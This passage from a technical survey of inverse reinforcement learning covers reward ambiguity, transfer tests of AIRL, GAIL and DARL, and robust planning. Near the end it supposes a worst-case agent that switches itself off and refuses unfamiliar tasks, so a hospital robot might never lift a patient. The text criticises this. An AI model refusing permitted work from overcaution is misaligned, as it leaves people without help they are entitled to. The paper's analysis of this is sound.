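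This also limits what researchers can learn from a good score. Every reward in a soft-optimal expert's feasible set has the same STARC canonical form in the environment where the expert acted, so a method that returned any of them would get a perfect score there, whatever prior or penalty it used to choose. To test that choice, researchers have to compute the distance under different dynamics. In the swapped world, the log-policy reward and "Y is good" would be the maximum distance apart.

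More data doesn't show whether a normalisation is correct. Van der Laan and colleagues derive confidence intervals for normalised rewards. These intervals narrow with more data, but their derivation assumes that the normalisation is correct.

A normalisation can be more than a convention if something outside the demonstrations supports it. An economist may have good reason to think that a customer who buys nothing gets no immediate benefit. Van der Laan and colleagues also allow for separate measurements of the reference policy's rewards. In the two-state example, two such measurements would be enough to single out one reward. If staying were worth 0 in X and 2.77 in Y, only "Y is good" would fit both the measurements and the behaviour.

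## Which rewards deep methods recover in tests

To test which reward a deep method recovers, researchers need an expert whose reward they already know. They usually train one by reinforcement learning, record its behaviour, hide its reward and run the IRL method on the recording. They can then check the result in three ways:

- The distance test compares the recovered reward with the true one, using a measure such as EPIC or STARC.
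- The retraining test trains a new agent from scratch on the finished reward, in the original environment, and measures its return under the true reward.
- The transfer test also trains a new agent from scratch, but after the researchers have changed the dynamics.

As the previous section explained, the distance between two rewards depends on which transitions the researchers include, and an agent can do badly because of its training algorithm rather than its reward. If an agent passes the retraining test, the reward supports the expert's behaviour in the original environment, but so does every other reward in the feasible set. Researchers can tell which of these rewards the method recovered only by testing it under new dynamics.

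In the two-state example, suppose "Y is good" is the true reward. The table shows the true reward per step that a soft-optimal agent earns after training on each of four rewards that fit the expert perfectly.

| Recovered reward | Original world | Actions swapped |
|---|---|---|
| "Y is good" | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| The L1 penalty's choice | 2.22 | 1.07 |
| The Gaussian prior's choice | 2.22 | 0.84 |
| The log-policy reward | 2.22 | 0.55 |

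An agent that acts at random earns 1.39 in either world, so after the swap, training on any of the last three rewards is worse than not training. The ranking depends on what the expert wanted. If the log-policy reward were the true one, then after the swap an agent trained on "Y is good" would earn −1.33 per step, a random agent −0.92, and an agent trained on the log-policy reward −0.50. The transfer test also can't distinguish "X is bad" from "Y is good", because the two would get the same scores under any dynamics unless the agent could leave.

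Many papers report only an imitation score, which is the true return of the policy that trained alongside the reward. That policy learned from a reward that changed throughout training, so its score doesn't measure whether the final reward could train another agent.

### AIRL in small worlds, a maze and a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random problems with 16 states and four actions, where the reward was 1 for any action in one particular state and 0 everywhere else. When they restricted the learned reward to depend only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. When they let it depend on the action too, AIRL returned a shaped version of the expert's advantages. This less restricted version could also have represented the true reward, which is much simpler than a table of advantages, but training didn't find it.

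They then drew new transition probabilities and trained agents on each reward. Agents trained on the state-only reward behaved optimally, while those trained on the state-action reward did only marginally better than acting at random.

Two larger transfer tests used simulated bodies. In the first, a point had to go left around a wall to reach a goal in a small maze, but right around it in the test maze. Only agents trained on AIRL's state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Agents trained on state-action rewards returned to the old route, which a wall now blocked.

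In the second test, the expert was a four-legged "ant" that ran forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. An agent trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130, compared with 316 for an agent trained on the true reward. The AIRL agent learned to turn to face the right way and crawl on its hind legs, which the expert had never done. None of the alternatives moved forward. GAIL's policy, which had been close to optimal on the intact ant, scored −59.

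The state-only restriction wasn't enough by itself. Fu and colleagues also applied it to GAN-GCL, an older adversarial method that classifies whole trajectories instead of single steps. GAN-GCL scored −43 on the ant with the restriction and −45 without it. The method had trouble learning a useful reward even for the original task.

Choosing between versions of AIRL by imitation score would have meant picking the kind of reward that failed to transfer. The state-action version imitated the expert better than the state-only version on each of four standard control tasks, and on the simulated cheetah it scored 1,840 against 892.

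### Rewards that fail from scratch

Some rewards learned through adversarial training fail to reproduce the expert's behaviour even in the environment where they were learned. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022, *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*) trained GAIL on four simulated robots with eight demonstrations each. The policies GAIL learned earned 97% to 108% of the expert's return. But when they trained new agents on the finished rewards in the same environments, none reached the expert's level.

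They attribute this partly to the forgetting that Fu and colleagues had described. To check this, they saved GAIL's classifier every five iterations while training on the cheetah. They also recorded a separate agent as it learned from the true reward, which gave them examples of running at every skill level. The early classifiers could distinguish poor running from the expert's. The final ones gave higher rewards to poor running than to good running, so a new agent trained on them would learn to run poorly.

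A reward that is higher for running badly than for running well is outside the feasible set. The same fault may explain why Glazer and colleagues couldn't retrain their robot arm on a finished reward.

Luo and colleagues' method, DARL, makes two changes to GAIL. It averages the rewards from all the saved classifiers, so that some of them can still identify a beginner's behaviour. It also gives the classifier a compressed description of each state and action, trained to contain as little information as possible about the next state. This should make it harder for the classifier to build shaping into the reward. On the cheetah, averaging alone was enough to retrain an agent in the original environment, but an agent trained on the same reward learned nothing once gravity changed. With both changes, retraining worked in both settings. Forgetting and shaping therefore seem to be separate problems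 that need different fixes.

Luo and colleagues tested the learned rewards under altered gravity by training agents on them and counting how often an update changed the learned return and the true return in the same direction. Two unrelated rewards would agree about half the time.

| Robot | DARL | AIRL, state-only | AIRL, state-action | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
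| HalfCheetah | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Walker2d | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

AIRL's state-only reward does badly here, even though it succeeded on the maze and the disabled ant. Fu and colleagues used a linear reward function in those tests, whereas Luo and colleagues used a network with three hidden layers, which can fit many more rewards that work only near the expert's behaviour. The larger network may be one reason for the worse result, but neither group compared the two designs.

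DARL's performance was sensitive to the weight on its second change, which ranged from 0.0003 for the hopper to 1 for the ant. An engineer who didn't know the true reward would have no obvious way to choose this weight. When Luo and colleagues changed joint damping as well as gravity, the ant trained on DARL's reward did much worse than GAIL's old policy did without retraining.

### Blaming the learning algorithm

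Two papers from 2024 examine whether AIRL's faults come from the algorithm that trains its policy. They compare proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns from fresh samples of the current policy, with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses samples from older policies and adds an entropy bonus to the reward.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that AIRL imitated faster and better with SAC than with PPO, but the rewards it recovered with SAC transferred poorly. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, too, the better imitator produced the less useful reward.

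They fix this by learning the reward with PPO and then training the new agent with SAC. They tested transfer three times between mazes with different layouts, once with the disabled ant, and once with an ant whose legs were twice as long. In all five tests, the new agent did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC did badly whichever algorithm trained the new agent. Using PPO for both stages also worked well in the simplest maze, but SAC's better exploration helped in the others. Rewards saved at six points late in training all transferred well, so forgetting doesn't seem to have been a serious problem in these runs.

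The explanation that Zhang, Liu and colleagues give is SAC's entropy bonus. They prove that if the true reward is r(s), the reward recovered with SAC is

r′(s) = r(s) + γE[f(s′)] − f(s) + γαE[log π(a′|s′)]

where f is a shaping potential, α is the weight on entropy and π is the expert's policy. The last term depends on the policy, which depends on the old dynamics, so it becomes misleading when the dynamics change. With PPO the term disappears.

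The proof assumes that the expert maximises reward alone while the learner maximises reward plus entropy. If the expert were soft-optimal with the same α, the extra term would cancel. SAC's bonus also makes the learner count entropy twice, because AIRL's formula already has it maximise f plus entropy. If f is the log-policy reward in the two-state example and SAC's entropy weight is one, the learner would choose the expert's usual action 67% of the time instead of 80%, and the classifier would have to distort f to bring the learner's behaviour closer to the expert's.

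In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and colleagues propose the same repair and report the same five tests, but blame the noise from reusing old samples. An algorithm that reuses samples may weight each one by the ratio of the current policy's probability for the action to the older policy's. The ratio averages one, but its variance grows as the policies become less alike, and they argue that the resulting instability spoils the recovered reward. The argument applies poorly to SAC, because standard SAC reuses samples without such ratios. PPO does use one when it makes several passes over a batch.

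The two explanations lead to different predictions. If entropy is the cause, an algorithm that reuses old samples without an entropy bonus should recover a good reward. If reuse is the cause, that algorithm should recover a bad reward, and PPO should still work with a large entropy bonus added. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried TD3, which reuses samples and has no entropy bonus, but its gradients vanished during imitation, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right. Neither paper reports a test of PPO with an extra entropy bonus.

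Neither explanation can account for the results under altered gravity. Luo and colleagues used PPO throughout, and their agents learned well from the true reward, yet AIRL's state-only rewards still gave poor guidance. They attribute this to the reward network, which forgets how to score the behaviour of unskilled agents and learns rewards that depend on the training environment's dynamics. Both kinds of fault could be real, and which one matters more may depend on the task.

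### One algorithm, two programs

Different implementations of the same method can recover different rewards. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built a set of small tasks that each test one ability, and ran several public implementations of the same algorithms on them with 15 random seeds. On a parabola-tracing task, one implementation of AIRL came close to the expert and another did worse than random. The order reversed on a task of walking to a nearby goal. They mostly left the settings at their defaults, so the gap includes differences in tuning as well as in code.

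The three implementations of GAIL also had different biases because of the reward formulas described earlier. One favoured ending episodes early, and the other two favoured prolonging them. Each performed like an expert on the task that suited its bias and worse than random on the opposite one.

One of the tasks, InitShift, resembles the two-state world with swapped actions. The expert starts at the root of a small tree and goes right twice to reach a leaf worth 2. The learner starts one step down the left branch, where going right leads to a leaf worth −1 and going left leads to one worth +1. The demonstrations contain no information about these two leaves, so the best a method can do is guess. Methods with state-only rewards scored close to random. Methods with state-action rewards did worse than random, because the expert had only gone right and the learned rewards favoured that action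 everywhere.

DERAIL scores the policy that trains alongside the reward, so most of its results are imitation scores, which can mislead in the same way as before. On a list-sorting task, the true reward depended only on states, but AIRL scored higher when its reward could also depend on actions. Freire and colleagues suggest that a reward for the correct action makes planning easier. That helps the imitator, but such a reward is less likely to still work if the effects of the actions change.

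### Reading the reward instead of training on it

Researchers can also examine a learned reward directly. Michaud and colleagues did this with networks they had trained by regression on the true rewards for transitions from an expert policy. This is easier than IRL because every training example includes the true reward. Any mistakes therefore come from the network and its narrow data rather than from the ambiguity of behaviour.

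A saliency map measures how much a network's output changes when each pixel changes. To compute the reward properly in the goal-block grid described earlier, the network would have to find the goal in the frame before the move, since the agent hides it afterwards. The map showed that the output depended little on that frame, which led to the guess that it depended only on whether any goal block was visible. Tests on hand-made images supported the guess. With two goal blocks and the agent covering one of them, the output was about 0 instead of 1, and with many blocks it was well below zero.

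In a new grid with two goals, agents trained on this wrong reward did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward. When an agent covered one goal, the other stayed in view, so the reward's output reached only about 0. The output was slightly negative everywhere else, so the agent still had a reason to go to a goal.

In the Atari game Seaquest, the network relied most on the score display, which changes at the same moment as the reward. In Breakout, the display updates one frame too late to be useful, and the network relied on the ball instead. Michaud and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards, with the score shown and with it hidden.

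| Game | Return with true reward | Return with learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360 | 142 |
| Breakout, score hidden | 259 | 90 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 |

Hiding the score made the Seaquest reward much noisier, but the agent earned 58% as much as one trained on the true reward. In Breakout, the network's output depended on something sensible and did not change when the score was hidden, yet the agents earned only 35% to 39% as much as those trained on the true reward. A saliency map can show what a reward depends on, but it is a poor predictor of how well an agent trained on that reward will perform.

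Rewards learned from preferences provide more evidence about what networks rely on. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained networks on about 52,000 comparisons between simulated robot trajectories, which they labelled using the true reward. Test accuracy is the share of new comparisons that the network got right, and the other columns show the success rates of agents trained on each reward.

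| Task | Test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. High joint speeds correlated slightly with success in the training data, and the agent could reach speeds far higher than any in the examples. The feeding robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. Nearly all the examples approached from the front, so the network had learned to reward a smaller signed distance, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. The learned rewards gave these failures higher totals than successful agents received, so the training algorithm did not cause them.

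In the reaching task, Tien and colleagues removed distractors, which are inputs such as joint angles that don't affect the true reward. Performance improved almost in proportion to the number removed. Removing distractors didn't help in the feeding task, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which does affect the true reward.

Their results also show how a distance test can go wrong. Adding noise to the preferences produced rewards that were closer to the true reward under EPIC on the training data, but further from it on the states that the trained agents visited, and the agents performed worse.

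Whether a method learns the right reward or a spurious one can depend on chance. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) had an agent carry a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples as the agent moves and settles when it stops, so in trajectories that end at the goal, still water predicts success. Standard preference learning learned to reward the goal in some runs and still water in others, depending on the random seed. On a version with lava, it gave an average return of 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8 over five runs. Choosing more informative comparisons and ranking all the chosen trajectories raised the average to 17.7 and cut the standard deviation to 2.0. Better data could distinguish these two rewards because an agent can also stand still away from the goal. If two rewards differ only by shaping, however,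 comparing trajectories can't distinguish them, except through any effect of where the trajectories start and end.

### How much evidence there is

In the IRL experiments, researchers recovered goal-like rewards when they had ruled out some of the alternatives, usually by making the reward depend only on states. When rewards could also depend on actions, AIRL tended to return something close to the expert's policy. The regression and preference experiments showed a different failure, in which the network learned a cue that happened to accompany success. In both cases, the reward can look excellent on data like the training data.

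This pattern rests on a few experiments. The transfer results for PEMIRL and both of the 2024 repairs also come from Fu and colleagues' maze and disabled ant, or close variants, usually with about five random seeds. The goals in these tests are to reach a place or move forwards, which a state-only reward can express well, so restricting the reward to states was nearly correct by design. An expert with preferences about actions, such as a driver who dislikes braking hard wherever the car is going, would be a harder test.

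Direct inspection of learned rewards is rarer still. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) knew of only one earlier attempt to interpret deep learned rewards, by Michaud and colleagues. Wehner and colleagues applied AIRL to a simulated rescue from a burning building and explained the learned reward by showing pairs of trajectories that start in the same state but receive different rewards. A second neural network, standing in for a human reader, predicted the reward better after learning from these pairs, though not perfectly. Such explanations can help a reader see which behaviour the learned reward scores highly, but they don't establish whether the expert wanted that behaviour.

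In 2025, Bou and colleagues retrained language models on an inferred toxicity reward. This was a retraining test, since the prompts were of the same kind as before. A transfer test would have to change the consequences of the model's words, for example by moving the model from single answers to long conversations in which an early reply affects what the user asks next.

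## Should safety rest on a choice the data cannot check?

Suppose someone rewires the two buttons in the two-state example so that "stay" moves the agent and "switch" keeps it in place. An agent that starts in X then plans with one of the four rewards below, which come from the earlier sections. All four fit the expert's original behaviour exactly.

| Reward | ν(Y) − ν(X) | What the agent does | Return lost by doing the opposite | Chance that the expert would press "stay" in X |
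|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Y is good" (state-only) | 2.77 | Goes to Y and remains there | 2.77 | 80% |
| The L1 penalty's choice | 0.92 | Remains in X, pressing "switch" | 0.92 | 39% |
| The Gaussian prior's choice | 0.55 | Remains in X, pressing "switch" | 1.66 | 30% |
| The log-policy reward | 0 | Remains in X, pressing "switch" | 2.77 | 20% |

The third and fourth columns leave out the entropy term. The last column is for a soft-optimal expert who has that reward and uses the rewired buttons.

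The agent's behaviour depends only on ν(Y) − ν(X). Every reward in the feasible set includes the term −0.5ν(s′), where s′ is the state that the button originally led to. The button now leads to the other state, so the shaping no longer cancels. Pressing the expert's less usual button is now worth ν(Y) − ν(X) − 1.386 more per step than pressing the usual one, so the agent should go to Y if ν(Y) − ν(X) is above 1.386 and remain in X if it is below.

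The right behaviour depends on whether the expert cared about the place or the button, and the demonstrations contain no evidence about that. Someone who takes the number 4 bus to work would normally take a different bus if the routes changed, but a bus enthusiast might stay on the number 4.

### Trusting one reward, guarding against the worst, or averaging

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* sorts existing methods into three groups. Best-case methods plan with any one reward from the feasible set, which works well if that reward is the true one. Worst-case methods choose the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest. Average-case methods minimise the expected loss under a prior.

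To compare them, suppose that only "Y is good" and the log-policy reward are possible, and that the agent starts in X. Remaining in X loses 2.77 if the first reward is true and nothing if the second is. Moving to Y for good does the reverse. A best-case method picks one of these policies and accepts the risk. A worst-case method can toss a coin between them, which gives an expected loss of 1.39 whichever reward is true. (Waiting in X for one step and then moving to Y for good does equally well.)

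An average-case method that weights the two rewards equally scores every policy from X the same. With weights of 51% and 49%, it chooses a policy that is optimal under the more probable reward.

The actual feasible set is unbounded, so for any policy, some reward that fits the behaviour makes the loss in the new environment arbitrarily large. A worst-case method therefore needs a limit on the rewards, and its result can depend on that limit. If each reward must lie between −1 and 1, ν(Y) − ν(X) can be at most 1.23, so every remaining reward favours staying in X and the method reports a worst-case loss of zero. If the limits are −3 and 3, the method's policy goes to Y with probability 0.44, and the reported worst expected loss is 3.9. The reward "Y is good" satisfies only the wider limits, so a developer who used the narrower ones would be confident only because they exclude the reward that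 matters.

Lazzati and Metelli criticise the worst-case approach because nobody knows what bias a particular bounded set introduces. They also consider the approach potentially too conservative and generally hard to compute. They prefer averaging, using a prior they built to remove the bias of the uniform prior. For a soft-optimal expert, this gives the log-policy reward and keeps the agent in X.

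### Measuring what the feedback leaves open

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, the same two researchers develop the worst-case approach and let the loss depend on how the reward will be used. They describe a problem by its feedback and its application. The feedback restricts the true reward to a feasible set, and the application specifies the possible outputs and the loss from each one under each reward.

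| Application | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a policy | A policy | Difference in return between the two policies |
| Planning in a new environment | A policy | Return lost relative to the best policy there |
| Planning under a cost limit | A policy within the limit | Return lost relative to the best such policy |
| Judging how strongly someone prefers one policy to another | A number | Error in the difference in return |
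| Recovering the reward | A reward | Distance from the true reward |

The robust output is the one whose largest loss over the feasible set is smallest. Lazzati and Metelli call that loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for the application:

uninformativeness = min over outputs x of (max over fitting rewards r of L(r,x))

A developer can compare this number with the largest loss they would accept, and collect more feedback if the number is higher. The same record can be informative for one application but not another. In the two-state example, the record's uninformativeness is zero for planning with the original buttons, because every fitting reward has the same best policy. It is 1.39 for planning with the rewired buttons when only the two candidates above are considered.

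Their experiment estimates how strongly a simulated person, Alice, prefers one driving policy to another. A three-lane road contains balls, squares and triangles, which are worth 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to Alice. The learner has one demonstrated policy, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories. Always steering right is worth 0.39 more to Alice than always steering left, but the feedback is consistent with any difference from −0.62 to 1.02, so the learner can't tell which policy she prefers. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrarily chosen reward that fits the feedback could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

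When the loss behaves like a distance, a method can at most halve the worst error, because a single output cannot be close to two candidates that are far apart. Skalse and Abate make the same point about choosing a reward from the middle of the feasible set. The loss in planning is not a distance, and the gain can be larger there. If the data show only that one policy is optimal, a constant reward fits them, but an agent planning with that reward might choose the worst policy available. An agent planning in the same environment loses nothing if its reward makes the observed policy the only optimal one.

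The robust reward can also lie outside the feasible set. Suppose there are three actions and two candidate rewards, (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5). An agent that trusts one candidate loses 1 if the other is true, while an agent that takes the third action loses 0.5 either way. Neither candidate, nor any weighted average of them, makes the third action strictly best. To make it strictly best, a method that must output a reward has to choose one that contradicts the feedback, such as (0, 0, 1). This reward leads to a sensible compromise, but it would mislead anyone who read it as a description of the expert's goal.

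Skalse and Abate use a stricter test, under which feedback is adequate only if every fitting reward leads to the same output. The rewards (1, 0, 0) and (0.9, 1, 0) fail this test, yet an agent that takes the first action can lose at most 0.1. Lazzati and Metelli use a similar case to argue for measuring the loss. (They recommend mixing the first two actions equally, but that would lose 0.5 under the first reward.)

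Uninformativeness also depends on how the developer models the expert. If a developer assumes that the expert is optimal rather than nearly optimal, the feasible set shrinks and the reported loss cannot rise. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that this assumption reduces the measurable error but may introduce a modelling error that the developer can't measure.

### Using a posterior to limit the risk

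The worst case may be a reward that almost nobody would have. With a posterior, a developer can set aside the least probable rewards and guard against the rest. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this with value at risk, a measure from finance:

1. Draw many rewards from the posterior.
2. For each reward, compute how much return the chosen policy loses compared with the best policy.
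3. Sort the losses and read off a high percentile, such as the 95th, going slightly further up the list to allow for the limited number of samples.

They suggest that a hospital robot that has learned to lift patients could keep requesting demonstrations until this bound is low enough.

In tests on 200 random grids, the 95% bound was 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine, and it held in 98% of cases. An earlier theoretical bound started at 143 and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. When the demonstrator sometimes acted at random but the method assumed near-perfect skill, the bounds were often too low.

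A driving test compared three policies after one demonstration of safe driving. The worst-case bound uses the reward that most penalises the difference in feature totals between the policy and the demonstration.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | 95% posterior bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the right lane and avoids cars | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Changes lanes at random and ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
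| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe policy last because the demonstrator used all three lanes and the safe policy mostly uses one. The bound is cruder than Lazzati and Metelli's rule, since it ignores which actions the demonstrator chose in each situation. But it shows that guarding against an implausible reward can make a policy that avoids every collision look the most dangerous.

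Brown and Niekum used a uniform prior throughout and left other priors to future work. In the grid tests, they drew the true rewards at random from the range the prior covers, so the prior suited the tests.

The two-state example shows how much the prior can matter. With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 1 and unlimited demonstrations, an agent that plans with the posterior mean stays in X after the rewiring. The posterior probability that moving to Y would be better is 18%, and the 95% bound on the loss from staying is 1.3. If "Y is good" is the true reward, the actual loss is 2.77. Increasing the prior standard deviation to 10 raises the bound to 28 with the same demonstrations.

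Inverse reward design, introduced by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues in 2017, applies similar caution to rewards that engineers write by hand. It treats the written reward as evidence of what the engineer wanted in the environment they had in mind, and infers a posterior over true rewards. In the main example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, without considering that it might later meet lava. Many true rewards are consistent with the written one, including some that heavily penalize lava. In simulation, agents that planned for the worst of these rewards tended to avoid the lava, while agents that followed the written reward literally often crossed it.

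If an engineer had written the log-policy reward for the two-state world, then under this method it would be evidence only that the behaviour it produces is good with the original buttons. "Y is good" would remain a candidate, so a cautious agent would have a reason to hesitate after the buttons were rewired.

### Errors that a good fit cannot reveal

The main argument against relying on an unchecked choice is that its errors appear only after deployment. The four rewards in the opening table all reproduce the expert's behaviour with the original buttons, so a developer who tested them only with those buttons would have no reason to worry about any of them. A mistake would first show in the agent's behaviour after something had changed, and by then the agent might have caused harm.

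Skalse and Abate prove that no inductive bias can solve this problem for every possible true reward. Suppose two true rewards produce the same behaviour but require different actions in a new environment. A learner with a fixed bias receives the same data in both cases and returns the same reward, so it must be wrong in at least one of them.

The change in the environment need not be large. They also prove that if the discount factor changes at all, the rewards that fit the same behaviour can differ from one another by as much as their measure allows, provided that the agent's actions affect where it goes. In the two-state example, this reward fits the expert exactly:

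- r(X,stay) = 8.39
- r(X,switch) = 19.78
- r(Y,stay) = −0.22
- r(Y,switch) = −11.61

With the original buttons and a discount factor of 0.6 instead of 0.5, an agent with this reward goes to X and stays there. If the rewards were larger, a smaller change in the discount factor would have the same effect.

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for changes in the dynamics, assuming that rewards can depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues add that if the agent can reach very different states in the new environment, the learned reward there depends mostly on the learner's inductive bias. Skalse and Abate conclude that people should use IRL cautiously and evaluate learned rewards carefully.

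### Reasons to rely on a bias anyway

Every method that generalises beyond its data needs an inductive bias, and even Armstrong and Mindermann accept that observers need normative assumptions. The proof above allows the true reward to be anything, but if experts only ever had state-only rewards, a learner restricted to such rewards would always pass the rewiring test. The reward in the discount example is mathematically possible, but few people would propose it to explain someone's behaviour.

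This is a good defence of a bias supported by outside evidence, but a weaker one of a bias that researchers chose because it makes a problem convex or keeps training stable. The L1 penalty and the zero-centred Gaussian prior are convenient, and both keep the agent in X, but their convenience is not evidence that the expert cared about buttons.

Some applications don't depend on which fitting reward is chosen. Skalse and Abate's results show that any of them will do for planning if the effects of actions never change. This covers much of imitation learning, which aims to reproduce behaviour in the setting where the expert demonstrated it. The model of the demonstrator still has to be right, and the developer has to judge whether the setting will stay the same.

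Worst-case rules can also prevent useful action. Suppose the agent in X can switch itself off, at a loss of 1 under either candidate reward. An agent following a worst-case rule would do so, because the lowest loss it could otherwise guarantee is 1.39. It would switch itself off even if the developer were 99% sure that the expert wanted Y, which would make the expected loss from moving to Y only 0.03. A robot that plans this way may refuse any task that involves something unfamiliar, so a hospital robot might never lift a patient.

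Researchers can also test a bias on tasks with known rewards. The transfer tests in the previous section did this, and some biases passed. These results are evidence of how often a bias is right, but only for experts like those tested, most of whom had goals that suited a state-only reward.

These replies justify using a bias, but they don't answer the objection to treating a good fit as evidence for that bias. They are strongest when mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, because the developer can then deploy the system and correct it. When mistakes are irreversible, the developer needs other evidence for the choice before deployment.

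### Checking the choice

The most direct check is to observe the expert in an altered environment. If the expert uses the rewired buttons, ν(Y) − ν(X) equals 1.386 plus the log-odds of pressing "stay" in X, so the frequency of "stay" presses in X determines this difference. Ten presses, eight of them "stay", would favour "Y is good" over the log-policy reward by about 4,000 to one. They would not distinguish "Y is good" from "X is bad", because that requires an environment that the expert can leave.

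Developers can't try every possible alteration to a real environment. Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the feedback that most reduces uninformativeness in the worst case over the data it might contain. This focuses effort on differences that affect the application. A developer who will use the reward only with the original buttons gains nothing from the rewiring experiment.

The learner can also ask the demonstrator questions. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compute the value at risk for each state where the robot might start, using the policy for the current MAP reward. The robot asks what to do in the riskiest state, updates its posterior and repeats until the highest risk falls below a chosen threshold. In their example, a person puts a vase in the middle of a table. The person may want it in the middle, anywhere on the table or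 above a cup, and one demonstration fits all three.

On 8 × 8 grids with 48 features, the risk-aware method reduced the loss faster than asking about random states or about states where the best action was most uncertain. Uncertainty about the action is a poor guide when every action leads to the same penalty. In another test, the robot showed trajectories and the person marked the good and bad parts. An older method that maximises information learned more from each trajectory, but it took 866 seconds per round, while the risk-aware method took 0.01 seconds.

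Brown and colleagues again assume a uniform prior, and their stopping rule covers only the environment used in the calculation. In the two-state example, with the original buttons and enough data, every remaining reward has the same best policy. The estimated risk then approaches zero, and the robot stops asking questions without having asked about the rewiring. It will ask about the rewiring only if the developer includes the rewired world in the calculation.

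Comparisons can reveal more about a reward than demonstrations if the person compares short pieces of behaviour. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited noisy comparisons between fragments of any length, including single steps, determine the reward of every possible transition. The proof assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, using only the rewards inside each fragment. In the two-state example, such comparisons would determine all four rewards and remove the ambiguity in ν. If people instead judge a step partly by where it leads, their answers mix reward with future value, and the ambiguity returns. The comparisons also exclude transitions that are impossible in the original environment, so if the reward depends on the next state, they may not determine it after the rewiring.

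Finally, someone can inspect the reward. A person who reads the log-policy reward can see that it favours pressing "switch" in X whatever that button does, and can ask whether the expert wanted that. Skalse and Abate cite work by Michaud and colleagues and by Jenner and Gleave as examples of this kind of evaluation. Inspection shows which reward a method chose, but someone who knows what the expert wanted still has to judge that choice. It may be easier to show the expert a simulation of the agent in X, pressing "switch" repeatedly. An expert who wanted the agent to be in Y would see the mistake at once.
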